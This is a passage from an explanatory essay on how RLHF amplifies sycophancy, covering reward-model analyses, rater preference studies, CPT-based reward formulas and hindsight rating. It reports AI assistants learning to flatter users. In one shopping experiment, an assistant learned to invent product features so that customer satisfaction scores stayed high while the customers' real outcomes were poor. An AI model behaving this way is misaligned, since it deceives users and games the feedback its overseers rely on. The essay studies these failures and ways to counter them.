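A preference for flattery among raters doesn't always make a model more sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when it does. Suppose a user states a false belief and the original model agrees with it in a share $p$ of its answers. Let $r$ be an answer's reward and $b$ the strength of training. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{br}$ over the answers that agree and $m_0$ the average over those that correct the user. Under ideal training, the share of agreeing answers becomes

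$$\frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}.$$

With $p = 0.2$, $m_1 = 3$ and $m_0 = 2$, agreement rises from 20% to 27%. If $m_1$ were smaller than $m_0$, training would reduce agreement. Because of the exponential, a few flattering answers with very high rewards can raise $m_1$ above $m_0$ even when agreeing answers score lower on average. Stronger training makes this more likely.

Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested or defended a wrong answer. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected them. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest.

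They propose subtracting $\frac{1}{b}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}$ from the reward of agreeing answers whenever this amount is positive and the user is wrong. In the example, that brings agreement back to exactly 20%. They prove that no other correction that prevents an increase in agreement changes the trained model less, but they didn't train a model with theirs. The builder also needs a program that detects when an answer agrees with a user who is wrong. A model trained against a faulty detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

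Newer evidence shifts some of the blame away from human raters. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large sets of human preferences. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and often in cases where the user was right. The results depended heavily on who the raters were. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, voters on the public site Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, whereas annotators recruited across five countries for another dataset slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

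This fits with Shapira and colleagues' result, since a preference that is weak on average can still be strong on many prompts. Neither study trained a model on the human data it examined, so it is still uncertain how much of the flattery in deployed chatbots comes from raters.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found two sources of sycophancy that don't depend on human raters. When an AI judge scored answers for qualities such as supportiveness, its instructions sometimes directly rewarded agreement. A small model trained on 20 such sets of instructions agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite qualities. The researchers had chosen the 20 qualities because they seemed likely to cause trouble.

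The larger effect involved no training. Placing a short profile of the user directly before their question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models, and by 21 points in the worst case. A developer can leave the profile out when a question calls for correction, but the answers will be less personal.

### Can a formula be flattered?

Someone who prefers CPT to learned reward models can reply that an agent can't raise its score under a fixed, explicit model by appealing to people's feelings. If the builder fixes the curves before training, as Lepel and Barakat assume, an agent in a traffic simulator can influence its score only through the delays it causes, and telling a simulated driver how patient she is won't change the result. The reply is right for this kind of agent, and it is one of the best arguments for specifying the human model explicitly.

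The protection ends when the agent's behaviour affects one of the formula's inputs. If the builder updates the reference point from what users say they expect, the agent can gain by lowering their expectations. If the builder refits λ every month to users' recent choices, the agent can gain by changing how they react to losses. The outcome may also be something a person reports. A pain-treatment assistant usually has to rely on the patient's pain score, which it could lower by making her reluctant to complain. Applying CPT to a reward model's scores brings back all the problems of the reward model.

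Freezing the formula prevents these problems but also preserves its mistakes. An agent can't alter the 1992 weighting curve by influencing people, but it can keep choosing long-shot gambles that the curve overvalues. Williams and colleagues doubt that any known way of removing an agent's incentive to influence people is enough without unrealistic assumptions. For an agent that has to talk to its users, a builder should therefore combine a frozen reference point with a cap on objective loss to limit the damage from any remaining influence.

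### Judging before the results are in

In its first statement about the GPT-4o update, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user who rates advice at the end of a conversation is rating it by the outcome she expects, and the advice has just shaped that expectation.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of valuing a conversation. The foresight value is the benefit the user expects, given her beliefs when the conversation ends. The hindsight value is the average benefit over outcomes drawn from a world model, a separate model that predicts what happens next. If the world model doesn't receive the conversation as input, a chatbot can't raise the hindsight value by making false promises, though the world model's predictions may still be wrong for other reasons.

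They tested the idea on a shopping assistant. The assistant can see every product's features, but the customer has to ask about them. The customer has one requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television. Buying nothing gives a utility of 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement gives −1. Buying a suitable product gives a utility equal to the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product gives the maximum utility of 1.

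A language model played the customers and compared pairs of conversations, either immediately or after seeing a simulated outcome. When trained on the immediate comparisons, the Llama-2-7b assistant learned to claim features that the products lacked. It reached a satisfaction score of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' true utility was −0.71. When it was trained on comparisons made after the simulated outcome, satisfaction was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18. True utility was still 0.12 when the small assistant model also simulated the outcomes, so the method didn't depend on a very accurate simulator.

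Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two versions of a newer assistant, Llama-3-8b. Participants rated the service on a scale from 1 to 5, once after deciding what to buy and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
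| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have seen no meaningful difference between the assistants. The failure appears as a gap between the two ratings, which a company can measure by asking just one more question.

However, the experiment made hindsight easy. Participants shopped for products to meet requirements the experimenters had given them, the assistant's replies were written in advance, and participants learned the truth within minutes. Both assistants had also learned from simulated customers. There seems to be no published replication, so the numbers are better evidence that early ratings can mislead than of how much hindsight would help elsewhere.

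A CPT agent trained in a simulator already has much of this protection, because its formula scores the simulated delay rather than the delay a driver was promised. An agent that learns from live ratings has to wait for the outcome, which slows training. Some users never return to give a second rating, and those who do may have trouble saying which piece of advice caused the result. Simulated outcomes avoid the wait but depend on the world model's accuracy.

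Even a delayed judgement can take in only a limited number of later steps. If each step counts 10% less than the one before, a judge who sees ten steps past the action can miss up to 31% of the total possible value, and one who sees 50 steps misses less than 0.5%. Harm that builds up slowly, such as dependency on a drug, may appear only after the judgement has been made.

Raters who judge in hindsight can also reward luck. After a month on the shortcut that adds an hour to one trip in 100, most commuters would be pleased with it because they would not have had the delay yet. The builder can correct for this by showing raters the range of simulated results and how often each occurs. But then the raters are judging a described gamble again, and may give the rare bad result far more weight than its probability warrants.
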